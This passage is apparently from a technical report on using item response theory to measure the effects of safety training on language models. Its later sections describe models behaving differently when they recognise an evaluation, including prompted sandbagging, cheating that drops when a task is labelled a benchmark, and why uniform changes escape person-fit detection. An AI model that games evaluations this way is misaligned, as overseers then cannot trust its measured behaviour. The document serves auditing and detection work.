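A full test of a safety-training method would have these steps:

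1. Calibrate the items on other models, without the model under test or its close relatives, and keep the difficulties and discriminations fixed from then on.
2. Divide the harmful requests at random into a set that training may use and a set that stays out of training.
3. Add harmless requests that look harmful, and some tests of ordinary ability.
4. Train several copies of the starting model on the safety data, each with a different random seed. Train several control copies for just as long on data without safety examples.
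5. Give the starting model and all the copies the same items, with the same system prompt, settings and judge.

The first step keeps every version of the model on the same scale. Recalibrating after training would shift that scale. When Hofmann and colleagues followed OLMo1-7B through pre-training, they left both it and the smaller OLMo1-1B out of the calibration.

Developers have to divide the requests randomly into training and test sets. Otherwise, they might train on the plainest requests and test on the subtle ones, and the two sets would differ even before training. Requests that share a template should go into the same set, because training on one is nearly the same as training on the others.

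The ability tests also guard against mistaking a damaged model for a safe one. Training can damage a model so badly that its harmful instructions don't work, and a judge that looks for harm would then count them as safe. *Refuse without Refusal* compares three ways of writing the example responses for safety training, and it found no consistent difference between the resulting models on six ability benchmarks.

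Control runs are necessary because any further training can change how a model handles harmful requests. Wachter and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety, especially for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Suppose θ changes by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 in three safety runs and by −0.3, 0 and 0 in three control runs. The averages are 0.9 and −0.1, so the estimated effect of the safety data is 1.0, with a standard error of 0.2 based on the variation between runs. All six runs begin from the same model, so an error in measuring that model cancels out of the difference. With only one run of each kind, we could not separate the effect of the data from random variation between seeds.

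A change in the system prompt could be mistaken for an effect of training, because an instruction to be cautious can by itself raise θ by more than a logit. The starting model must also be able to take the test. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares models that have only been pre-trained with versions trained to follow instructions. The pre-trained models cannot reliably write out an answer on a rating scale, so the study scored all the models by the probabilities they gave to numbered options. For four instruction-trained models, the resulting value profiles correlated with profiles from free answers at 0.98, 0.88, 0.74 and 0.54. Scoring two versions this way therefore makes them comparable but may measure something other than their usual behaviour. A test of safety training can avoid this problem by starting from a model that already follows instructions.

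### The training effect

The 2PL needs two more terms to describe the change:

P = σ(aⱼ(θ + T(δ + ζⱼ) − bⱼ)).

T is 0 before training and 1 after it. The general effect of training, δ, raises or lowers θ for every item, and ζⱼ is the additional effect on item j. Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same formula for a change of language instead of training. For a model at θ = 0 and an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, the chance of passing is 0.50 before training. After training, it rises to 0.68 if δ = 0.5, and to 0.90 if the item also has ζⱼ = 1.

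A nonzero ζ is differential item functioning between the two versions of the model. As with languages, the analyst cannot separate the general effect from the item effects using the responses alone, and so needs anchor items. The natural anchors are the items left out of training, with ζ fixed at 0 for each. However, training may not affect all of these items equally. If the safety data covers fraud but not weapons, for example, the model will probably improve more on the unseen fraud items than on the unseen weapons items.

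Suppose the test has 40 unseen items, all with a = 1.5 and b = 0, and training raises θ from 0 to 1.

| | θ | Chance of passing | Expected passes | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.21 |
| After | 1 | 0.82 | 33 | 0.27 |

The change has a standard error of √(0.21² + 0.27²), or about 0.34, so a rise of 1 is nearly three times its standard error. This is good evidence that the model improved on items like these, although a single run does not show that the safety data caused the improvement.

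Detecting a smaller effect takes more items. The test needs about 120 of these items to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0 to 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level. If the model starts at 2.5 and rises to 3, the test needs about 1,900, because the model already passes 98% of them. Developers usually apply more safety training to models that are already fairly safe, so existing benchmarks may be too easy to show whether the training helped.

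The calculation also assumes that the two sets of responses are independent once we know θ. But a model that answers the same prompts twice usually repeats most of its answers, even on items where the 2PL gives it a 50% chance of passing. Quirks of the model that affect both tests then partly cancel when we compute the change, so the true error of the change is smaller than 0.34. An analyst can therefore count the items that flip in each direction. A net gain of five passes is more convincing if five items changed from fail to pass and none changed back than if twelve changed to a pass and seven changed to a fail.

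### Ten memorised items

Suppose that ten of the 40 items were in the training data, and that training taught the model to refuse those ten requests but changed nothing else. Before training, the model passed five of the ten and 15 of the other 30. Afterwards it passes all ten and the same 15 others, so its total rises from 20 to 25. The table shows what we would conclude from a 2PL without item effects, both with these 40 items and with 400 items in the same proportions.

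| | 40 items, 10 memorised | 400 items, 100 memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Passes before | 20 | 200 |
| Passes after | 25 | 250 |
| Apparent rise in θ | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Standard error of the rise | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rise divided by its error | 1.1 | 3.6 |

A longer test reduces random error but doesn't correct for memorisation. Most analysts would dismiss the rise as noise on a 40-item test, but it would look decisive on a 400-item test, even though the model is no more cautious than before about requests it hasn't seen.

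The model passes 15 of the 30 unseen items both times, so the estimated change on those items is 0. But the standard error is again 0.34, so a real improvement of 0.6 would be hard to rule out. With 300 unseen items, the standard error would fall to 0.11, and we could be fairly confident that there was little or no general improvement.

The memorised items are also informative if someone recorded what was in the training data. If the model had really improved to θ = 0.34, it would have a 62.5% chance of passing each item and only a 0.9% chance of passing all ten.

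Without such a record, adding item effects to the 2PL can make the estimate worse. A common way to separate δ from the ζs is to assume that the ζs average zero. If δ + ζ is 3 for each of the ten memorised items and 0 for the other 30, the analyst would report the average, 0.75, as a general effect. That is more than twice the false gain from the simpler model. Using the unseen items as anchors correctly gives δ = 0, with ζ = 3 for the memorised items. A large ζ doesn't prove memorisation, though. Stewart and colleagues point out that a test for differential item functioning detects a difference but doesn't explain it, and a developer may have trained harder on one kind of request.

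### Uneven effects in drug trials

Medical researchers have already applied this kind of model to real experiments. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, analysed 24 randomised trials of antidepressants. The trials scored 5,313 patients on a 17-item scale covering symptoms such as low mood, guilt and insomnia. The drugs reduced depression on average, but the standard deviation of the effects on single items was nearly as large as the average effect, mostly because the drugs had larger effects on six core symptoms than on the rest.

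In simulations, Gilbert and colleagues found that ignoring such variation can make the standard error of the average effect up to 50% too small. This happens because the items are themselves a sample, and a different selection of symptoms would have given a different average. The same applies to harmful requests. If the ζs have a standard deviation of 1, the choice of 40 items adds an error of about 1/√40, or 0.16. Giving each prompt 25 times would reduce the random error in the earlier example from 0.34 to 0.07 but leave the 0.16 unchanged. Beyond a certain point, adding new prompts reduces the total error more than repeating existing ones.

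Uneven effects can also make safety training appear to work better on some models than on others when it doesn't. Suppose training has a larger effect on difficult items. A cautious model already passes the easy items, so most of its possible gains are on the difficult ones, while an incautious model has more to gain on the easy ones. In an analysis with a single δ, training would then appear to work better on cautious models, even if its effect on each item is the same for every model. Gilbert and colleagues found false interactions of this kind in their simulations, and they disappeared once the analysis included item effects.

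Estimates can also be biased when the effect of training varies between models. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) tests an IRT method that assumes a constant treatment effect. In its simulation, the true effect had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 across individuals, and the estimates were substantially biased. The effect of safety training could easily vary that much between models. It is safer to fix the item parameters beforehand, estimate the change in each training run separately, and average the results.

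### Telling the explanations apart

The next table gives the number of passes we would expect from three kinds of change. Each set has 40 items. A model passes an item by refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one.

| | Harmful, used in training | Harmful, unseen | Harmless, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 20 | 33 |
| General improvement | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Memorised items | 40 | 20 | 33 |
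| Blanket refusal | 33 | 33 | 20 |

Real training will often produce a mixture of effects. If the passes rise to 38 on the harmful requests from training and 28 on the unseen ones, but fall to 29 on the harmless ones, the model has become more cautious in general, memorised some requests and started to refuse more harmless ones. The change on the unseen harmful requests is the best estimate of the general effect, but whether it is an improvement depends on how many more harmless requests the model refuses.

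Existing models give a rough standard for how much θ on OR-Bench-Hard falls as θ on HarmBench rises. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, the two have a correlation of about −0.7, so a model one standard deviation higher on HarmBench is, on average, about 0.7 standard deviations lower on OR-Bench-Hard. Training that raises θ on HarmBench by 1 standard deviation and lowers θ on OR-Bench-Hard by only 0.2 does better than this pattern. But a control run is a better guide to what training does to one model.

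For tendencies that can be too strong or too weak, even the sign of δ is little evidence of whether training worked, because training should move the model into the ideal band from whichever side it starts on. One example is an item with a band from −1 to 1 and a = 1, under the two-sided formula of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues.

| θ before | θ after | δ | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
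|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | +2 | 7% | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 7% | 100% |
| −2 | 2 | +4 | 7% | 7% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | 89% | 89% |

The third model changed the most but did not improve, because it went from too little of the tendency to too much. Its success rate alone would suggest that training had no effect. An evaluator would need items that detect each kind of error separately, and should report both how far θ moved and how far it is from the band.

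### Exposed items and drifting parameters

Even if a developer keeps the test items out of the safety data, the items may still get into pre-training data, because public benchmarks appear on websites, in papers and in code repositories. Test-makers call this item exposure, and one result is parameter drift, a change in an item's difficulty over time. Suppose exposure lowers the difficulty of all 40 items in the first example from 0 to −1. A model whose θ is still 0 would then pass 33 of them, the same number as if its θ had risen to 1 and the difficulty had stayed at 0. The developer can't tell the two cases apart from the responses unless some of the items are new.

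*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes partial exposure as a mixture. If a share α of the items was in training, the overall pass rate is

(1 − α)P₀ + αP₁,

where P₀ is the pass rate on unexposed items and P₁ the rate on exposed ones. With α = 0.25, P₀ = 0.5 and P₁ = 1, the result is 0.625, as in the example of the ten memorised items. But α = 0.5 and P₁ = 0.75 also give 0.625. The pass rate therefore does not reveal how many items were exposed. Asking each of 40 questions 25 times doesn't provide 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about exposure either, since every question was either in the training data or not. The paper treats all the responses to one item as a single outcome for this reason.

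There is some evidence that seeing questions in training affects their IRT parameters. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, uses web searches to identify questions that a model could have seen in training. These questions had lower difficulty and lower discrimination than the others. Memorisation would produce this pattern, since it would let weak models answer the questions as reliably as strong ones. But questions about well-known facts are also more likely to be online, and they would be easier even without memorisation. Comparing the same questions before and after publication would give more convincing evidence.

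Evaluators can limit exposure by replacing items regularly, but each new item needs calibration. In their 2025 study of 172 language models, Truong and colleagues tried to avoid this step by training a model to predict a question's difficulty from its text. They also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty, rewarding it when the predicted difficulty was close to the target. In a later roadmap, they acknowledge that the questions' actual difficulty can still be far from the target.

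A before-and-after comparison can tolerate some of these errors. If every predicted difficulty is 0.5 too high, both estimates of θ are 0.5 too high and the change is still correct. Errors in discrimination don't cancel, so they distort the size of the change. If an analyst uses a = 2 when the true value is 1.5, a rise from 20 passes to 33 gives an estimated change of 0.75 instead of 1. The standard error shrinks in the same proportion, so the wrong value of a doesn't affect whether the change is statistically significant.

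Changes in difficulty also affect red-teaming, in which people or programs write attacks to make a model misbehave. Attackers respond to a safer model by writing better attacks, so the success rate can stay the same even though the model has improved. Truong and colleagues note that average attack success is then not a fair comparison. Giving both versions of the model all the attacks from both rounds of testing would put the versions on the same scale. But if developers trained the later version on the first round's attacks, those attacks are easier for it to resist and can't serve as anchors.

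### Following θ during training

Comparing two dates shows only the net change. In their roadmap, for example, Truong and colleagues estimated θ for four versions of GPT-3.5 on a safety benchmark.

| Version | Estimated θ |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | −0.63 |
| March 2023 | 0.79 |
| June 2023 | 0.99 |
| November 2023 | 0.02 |

Anyone who tested only the first and last versions would have found an improvement of 0.65 and missed the fall of 0.97 after June. On the 40-item test from the earlier example, that fall would be nearly three times its standard error, but the rise of 0.20 between March and June would be well under one standard error. The series shows that a commercial model's safety score can fall from one version to the next, but it can't isolate the effect of safety training, because OpenAI may have changed many things between versions and there was no control.

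The roadmap lets θ vary over time, written θ(t), and separates changes between tests from changes during a test. Only changes between tests matter here, because each prompt starts a new conversation. With dozens of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), an analyst can estimate each θ separately or estimate them together by assuming that θ changes gradually.

A random walk model is a simple way to combine an earlier estimate with a new test result. Suppose the estimate at one checkpoint is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3, and θ typically moves by about 0.2 before the next. The prediction for the next checkpoint is also 0.5, but its variance is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. If a short test at that checkpoint gives 1.1 with a standard error of 0.4, its variance is 0.16. Weighting the two by their precision gives an estimate of 0.77 with a standard error of 0.27, which is more precise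 than either alone. The roadmap describes more flexible versions. It also describes a simulation in which spreading a fixed number of items over more dates showed the trajectory's shape in more detail but made the estimate for each date less precise.

Assuming gradual change is risky when the purpose is to catch sudden failures. In this example, the estimate moves only 45% of the way from the prediction to the new result, so it would hide more than half of an abrupt fall. Truong and colleagues note that major updates can make a model's θ jump. When the training data or method changes, it would be better to start a new trajectory than to smooth across the change.

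Frequent testing can also influence the training. A developer who scores every checkpoint and releases the best one is mildly optimising the model for the test, which the roadmap assumes nobody does. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true θ of 1, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.27. The highest estimate will be about 1.4 on average. The released checkpoint therefore needs a final test on items that weren't used to choose it.

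*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) shows how much results can depend on which checkpoint is tested. It follows the open model OLMo-3 through post-training, using 76 tasks designed to reveal instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things such as resources or self-preservation as a means to other goals. After training on example responses, the model went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The share of outputs showing the tendency rose early in this stage, then fell to 22.4% at step 800, 17.1% at step 1,375 and 11.8% in the released model, below the level at the start of the stage.

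A test early in reinforcement learning would therefore have suggested that the training made the model worse, while a test at the end suggests the opposite. With 76 tasks, these percentages correspond to 17, 13 and 9 outputs, so the last two differ by only four. The study also compares each checkpoint with the starting point task by task, and the difference for the final model has a p-value of 0.009. But the study doesn't fit an IRT model, and we can't tell from a single sequence of checkpoints whether another run would follow the same path.

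Hofmann and colleagues report the most detailed IRT trajectories, though these trajectories track ability. They estimated θ for six models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each during pre-training. To measure how noisy a trajectory was, they added up the sizes of the changes between neighbouring checkpoints and divided by the net change from start to finish. A steady rise would score about 1. The table gives the averages over six benchmarks.

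| Method | 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random items | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| θ from random items | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| θ from adaptively chosen items | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing items adaptively. With 100 or more random items, converting accuracy to θ made little difference, but θ was more useful near the end of training. In the last 30% of one run, accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark showed no clear trend, while θ from adaptive items continued to rise.

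If adaptive tests were used to evaluate safety training, the model would take different items before and after training, which would make it harder to count flips or to compare memorised items with unseen ones. Adaptive tests could still be useful for frequent checks between the main tests, with a fixed set of unseen items at the beginning and end. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that their method could help in post-training, but they did not try it there and left post-trained models out of their calibration.

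### Scaling laws for θ

If θ follows a regular path during training, it should be possible to predict it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, tested this for abilities. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into it, in this case the computation used in pre-training. They found that θ rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computation C:

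θ = k log C + m.

The 2PL then converts θ into the probability of answering each question correctly. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation adds 0.5 to θ, and a model trained with 10²⁰ operations has θ = 0. A model trained with 10²² operations should then have θ = 1. On a question with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the predicted probability rises from 0.32 to 0.68.

The data came from 6,612 checkpoints of small models, with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of text. The team calibrated 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks on five of the mixtures. For the other 20, it estimated θ from 50 questions per benchmark and predicted which mixtures would do best at the largest size. (The paper puts the saving at 99.9%, but 50 questions on each of ten benchmarks make 500, a saving of 98.7%.)

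The predictions were about as good as those of the best conventional scaling law on three benchmarks and more reliable on four. They showed no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the questions on these benchmarks. For example, the standard deviation of the difficulties was 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge. But questions of similar difficulty can still be informative about models whose ability is close to that difficulty, so low discrimination or a lack of real differences between the mixtures may be a better explanation. Hofmann and colleagues got a clear signal from HellaSwag, but with a much larger model and for a different purpose.

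The method gains much of its efficiency by using probabilities instead of passes and failures. In a simulation of the Rasch model, calibrating the items took two test-takers with probabilities and at least 64 with passes and failures. This efficiency may be harder to achieve on safety benchmarks, because the simulated probabilities had an error of only 0.01. Researchers can read a probability directly from the model on multiple-choice questions, but they usually have to estimate the probability of a free-text refusal by repeated sampling. For a prompt that the model refuses half the time, an error of 0.01 requires about 2,500 responses.

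There is also little reason to expect a simple scaling law for refusals. Pre-training steadily improves a model's predictions, but a developer may make the model more cautious in one stage of post-training and less cautious in the next because users complain about refusals. The results for GPT-3.5 and OLMo-3 both changed direction.

Another of the paper's experiments would be worth repeating with safety items. The team estimated θ from the easier questions on a benchmark and used it to predict performance on the harder ones, with small errors. An evaluator could similarly check whether a change in θ on mild requests predicts the change on severe ones. If it did, routine tests could omit some of the most dangerous prompts. The separate traits within HarmBench suggest that such predictions would fail for some kinds of request.

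### What researchers have tried

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted an IRT model to a language model's responses before and after safety training. Researchers have tried most of the parts of this approach separately, in other settings.

| Part of the design | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|
| θ over many checkpoints, with items calibrated on other models | Abilities in pre-training (Hofmann and colleagues) |
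| Predicting θ from the amount of training | Abilities in pre-training (Truong and colleagues, *Item Response Scaling Laws*) |
| θ on a safety benchmark over time | Four versions of GPT-3.5, without a control (Truong and colleagues, roadmap) |
| IRT on models trained in a known direction | Political opinions (Wachter and colleagues) |
| An average effect with item-specific deviations | Antidepressant trials (Gilbert and colleagues) |
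| Harmful and harmless requests under different kinds of safety training | Pass rates without IRT (*Refuse without Refusal*) |
| Short IRT tests to compare safety-training methods | Proposed only (Fonseca Rivera and colleagues) |

The political study comes closest to a check against known training, but it used the same six models for calibration and testing, so the test was not independent.

A first test of safety training would not be expensive. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their item parameters for eight benchmarks, and OLMo-3 has public checkpoints from its post-training. Running the benchmarks on those checkpoints would show how refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones change together. The benchmarks are public, so the test would also need new prompts that cannot have been in OLMo-3's training data. Finding out whether the safety data caused the changes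 would require repeating the training with and without that data, which costs far more than the testing.

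## Detecting answers that do not reflect a model's ordinary behaviour

The methods so far assume that a model answers test items as it would answer the same questions in ordinary use. This assumption fails if the model becomes more cautious when a prompt looks like a test, or if the company serving it has quietly swapped in a different version. Educational testers have a similar problem with students who copy answers or stop trying halfway through. One of their tools is person fit, which measures how well a test-taker's responses match the pattern expected at their θ.

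### How surprising a pattern is

Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, describes l_z as one of the most popular person-fit statistics based on IRT. It dates from 1985. The analyst takes l, the logarithm of the probability of the whole response pattern at θ, subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation. For items with only a pass or a failure, this comes to

l_z = Σ wᵢ(Xᵢ − Pᵢ) / √(Σ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)), with wᵢ = ln(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ)).

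Here Xᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and Pᵢ is the probability of a pass at the test-taker's θ. The weights are positive for easy items and negative for hard ones, so failing an easy item or passing a hard one lowers l_z.

Suppose we know a model's θ, and its chances of passing five items are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Chance of a pass | Weight | Added to the sum by a pass | Added to the sum by a failure |
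|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.22 | −1.98 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.28 | −1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | −1.11 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | −1.98 | 0.22 |

The standard deviation of the sum is 1.22. If the model passes the three easiest items, the sum is 0.99 and l_z is about 0.8. If it passes the three hardest, the sum is −6.17 and l_z is about −5.1. Both patterns have three passes, but the first has a probability of 0.26 and the second 0.0002.

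In practice the analyst has to estimate θ from the same responses, and the estimate shifts to fit them. Sinharay explains that l_z then varies less than a standard normal variable, even on long tests, so anyone who uses the normal distribution to set a cut-off will flag too few test-takers. The remedy is to subtract a term from the variance under the square root, which becomes

Σ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) − (Σ wᵢPᵢ′)² / I(θ),

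where Pᵢ′ is the slope of the item's curve at θ and I(θ) is the test's Fisher information.

The correction is zero in the five-item example if the items have equal discriminations, because their difficulties are spread evenly around θ. It can be large on a safety benchmark that a model mostly passes. Suppose the model has a 0.95 chance of passing half of the items and a 0.8 chance of passing the rest, and all discriminations are 1. The uncorrected l_z has a standard deviation of only 0.35, so a cut-off of −1.28, which should flag 10% of ordinary test-takers, would flag almost none. If every item had the same chance of a pass, person fit would be useless, because any set of ten passes would be as likely as any other.

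### Models told to be cautious

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether l_z can reveal a model that behaves differently during an evaluation. They gave a model 196 direct requests from HarmBench, with a system prompt saying that this was an evaluation and that the model should be as cautious as possible. They call this behaviour sandbagging, which usually means doing badly on a test on purpose, but here it makes a model look safer than it is.

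The extra caution applied either to every request (uniform), only to the category of harm where the model was weakest (targeted), or only to requests containing a trigger phrase (triggered). The prompt also had three versions, called plain, persona and incentive. The auditor did not know which runs used the special prompt and had no ordinary run of the same model for comparison.

The test flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or less. This cutoff was the 10th percentile among 171 models without the special prompt, so the test flagged 10% of them. The table shows how many runs it flagged.

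| Prompt | Targeted | Triggered | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Persona | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Incentive | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 90% | 97% | 35% |

Person fit caught most of the selective changes and missed most of the uniform ones. The counts are small, so the true rate behind the 90% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 98%. A shorter test of 100 items worked about as well. With the plain prompt, person fit flagged all 11 targeted runs and one of the 11 uniform runs.

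Taking the cut-off from real models avoids the problem with the normal distribution. But the 10% false-alarm rate is an average over the 171 models, and l_z probably varies less for the most cautious models, which would make them harder to flag. The rate could also be higher for a new model, since its answers were not used to calibrate the items.

Even with a false-positive rate of 10%, false alarms can outnumber real cases. If 50 of 1,000 models changed their behaviour selectively, a test that catches 90% of them would flag 45, along with 95 of the other 950. About one in three flagged models would be a real case. If only ten models had changed, the share would be about one in twelve. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat the 10% rate as a policy choice about how many ordinary models an auditor is willing to re-examine unnecessarily.

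A low l_z also doesn't show what caused the odd pattern. Especially heavy training on requests about weapons would produce a pattern similar to targeted caution, even though the model behaves that way with everyone. Restricting the test to direct requests helps because it excludes the copyright items, on which models differ for reasons unrelated to caution.

### Why a uniform change looks ordinary

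Suppose a test has 20 easy items with difficulty −1 and 20 hard items with difficulty 1, all with discrimination 1.5. A model at θ = 0 refuses 16 of the easy requests and four of the hard ones. Ten of the hard requests belong to one category of harm, and the model normally refuses two of those. The table shows the results if the model starts to refuse all ten, and if it becomes more cautious about everything.

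| Behaviour | Easy requests refused | Hard requests refused | Estimated θ | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | 4 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Cautious about one category | 16 | 12 | 0.88 | −2.9 |
| Cautious about everything | 19 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.1 |

Both kinds of caution raise the total to 28 refusals and the estimated θ to 0.88. A model whose θ is always 0.88 should refuse about 19 easy requests and nine hard ones. The model that is cautious about one category refuses fewer easy requests than that, so its l_z falls, while the model that is cautious about everything fits almost perfectly.

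This is because, under the 2PL, if caution adds δ to θ on every item, the chance of a refusal becomes σ(a(θ + δ − b)), exactly the chance for an ordinary model whose trait level is θ + δ. No statistic based only on the responses and the item parameters can tell the two apart. The uniform runs that person fit did flag must have departed from this ideal case, for example because the prompt affected some requests more than others. That may be why the incentive prompt was easier to detect, though the flag rates alone can't confirm it.

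### Comparing a model with its own past

Comparing a model's θ with an earlier estimate does reveal a uniform change. In the audit experiments, uniform caution raised θ by a median of 1.69 and by as much as 3.94, while the targeted and triggered changes raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. A rise of 1.69 would take an average model above about 95% of the others.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated θ from 40 items and flagged a run if the change was larger than the smallest gap that 40 items can resolve at that level. This test caught 84% of the uniform runs, including all 17 runs with the plain and persona prompts that person fit had missed. Together, the two tests caught 94% to 97% of the runs for each kind of change. Using both also produces more false alarms. If each test independently flagged 10% of ordinary models by mistake, the pair would flag 19%.

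An auditor cannot tell from a change in θ alone what caused it. The developer may have updated the model between the two tests, in which case the new θ is a valid estimate of how it now behaves. A newly released model also has no earlier estimate to compare against, so person fit is the only one of these checks that an auditor could use on it.

### Response fingerprints

Two different models can have almost the same θ. Among the 134 models with complete scores, a 40-item test could separate 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs on at least one of the eight benchmarks. Of the remaining 41 pairs, 24 were of models from the same developer. The models in these 41 pairs still had different scored responses on a median of 1,052 items across the benchmarks, about a fifth of the total, and no pair of models differed on fewer than 284 items.

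A response fingerprint uses these differences to identify a model. The auditor stores each model's scored responses to a fixed set of items and later checks which stored set best matches a service's new responses. This doesn't require estimating θ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the method by collecting a second set of responses to 500 items from each of 16 services, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Two catalogue entries probably serve the same model under different names, because they disagreed with each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of items, slightly less than each disagreed with itself when tested twice (10.0% to 10.2%).

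An auditor has to know how often the same service gets different verdicts on the same item, and this depends heavily on the judge. The median mismatch rate was 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer, or about 14 items in 500. On TruthfulQA, where a response passes if its similarity score exceeds a threshold, it was 25%, or 125 items in 500. A count of 100 mismatches would therefore clearly indicate a different model on Do-Not-Answer but could be ordinary noise on TruthfulQA.

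The same comparison can reveal a change over time. One service's responses to TruthfulQA differed on 33.6% of items from those it had given two months earlier, while the team's resampling suggested that only 2.0% should have differed by chance. The service's behaviour had probably changed, even though 33.6% is unremarkable next to the median of 25%. A fingerprint cannot show whether the company replaced the model or changed something else, such as the software that runs it.

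### Prompted caution and evaluation awareness

The main limitation of these experiments is that the models changed their behaviour because a prompt instructed them to. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that models trained to vary their behaviour are likely to be harder to catch. The detection rates may therefore overstate how often these methods would catch a model that changes its behaviour without an explicit instruction.

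Whether models do this depends partly on evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. *Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. A model can have both, in which case its θ would be a fair estimate of its ordinary behaviour, however often it recognised a test.

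Evaluation awareness is now common in the strongest models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, so we cannot infer from this figure how far off any estimate of θ is.

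Anthropic's own measure is more closely tied to behaviour because it requires internal signs that a model treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2 met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, and a correction to θ would require both.

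A few experiments have found that models behave differently when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. In log-odds, these are reductions of 1.9 and 0.2. The reduction for Fable 5.2 is about as large as the typical effect of telling a model to be cautious in the audit experiments, although the opening line did not ask for caution. These are tentative results from a single task, and peralice presents them as such.

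Testing can also make models behave worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the purpose of the evaluation did, and true and false statements of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. An estimate of θ from a test may therefore be too low as well as too high. The result also suggests that in the audit experiments, instructing models to be cautious probably mattered more than telling them they were being evaluated.

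Auditors may not be able to correct for a model's awareness of being tested by discounting the items where its written reasoning mentions a test. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* found that, across 32,000 responses from six models, signs of an evaluation in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than mentions of an evaluation in the reasoning did. These results are correlational, but they concern refusals, the behaviour that most of the safety benchmarks score.

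If a model suspects a test on almost every item and reacts the same way each time, its answers change almost uniformly, which is the case where person fit did worst. An earlier θ would help only if the model did not react to tests when that θ was estimated. A matching fingerprint would show only that the model still behaves under test as it did before.

### When every calibration model reacts to the test

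The item parameters are estimated from test responses. If all the calibration models behave differently under test than they ordinarily do, the parameters describe their test behaviour, and the response matrix contains no evidence of the difference.

Suppose all discriminations are 1 and the models' average θ in ordinary use is 0. When tested, the models become more cautious by 1.5 on average, model A by 0.5 and model B by 2. The table shows one request whose difficulty in ordinary use is 1.

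| Model | θ in ordinary use | Refuses in ordinary use | Refuses under test | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 27% | 62% | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 38% | 50% | −0.5 |
| B | 0 | 27% | 73% | 0.5 |

The analyst sees only the refusals under test. Since the usual convention sets the average θ to 0, the request's estimated difficulty is −0.5 instead of 1. With that difficulty, the estimated θs predict all three refusal rates under test exactly, so l_z is normal. But the request seems much easier to refuse than it is in ordinary use, and B ranks above A although A is more cautious with real users.

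If a reaction to testing affects one model equally on all items, it changes that model's θ. If it affects all models equally on one item, it changes that item's difficulty. Person-fit statistics can detect only the remaining case, in which particular models react to particular items.

Psychometricians have methods for calibrating on data that include abnormal responses. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) explains that such responses can seriously distort the results if analysts ignore them. Analysts can remove test-takers with poor person fit or give them less weight. Both methods need a majority of normal test-takers as a reference, so no model will stand out if all of them react to the test.

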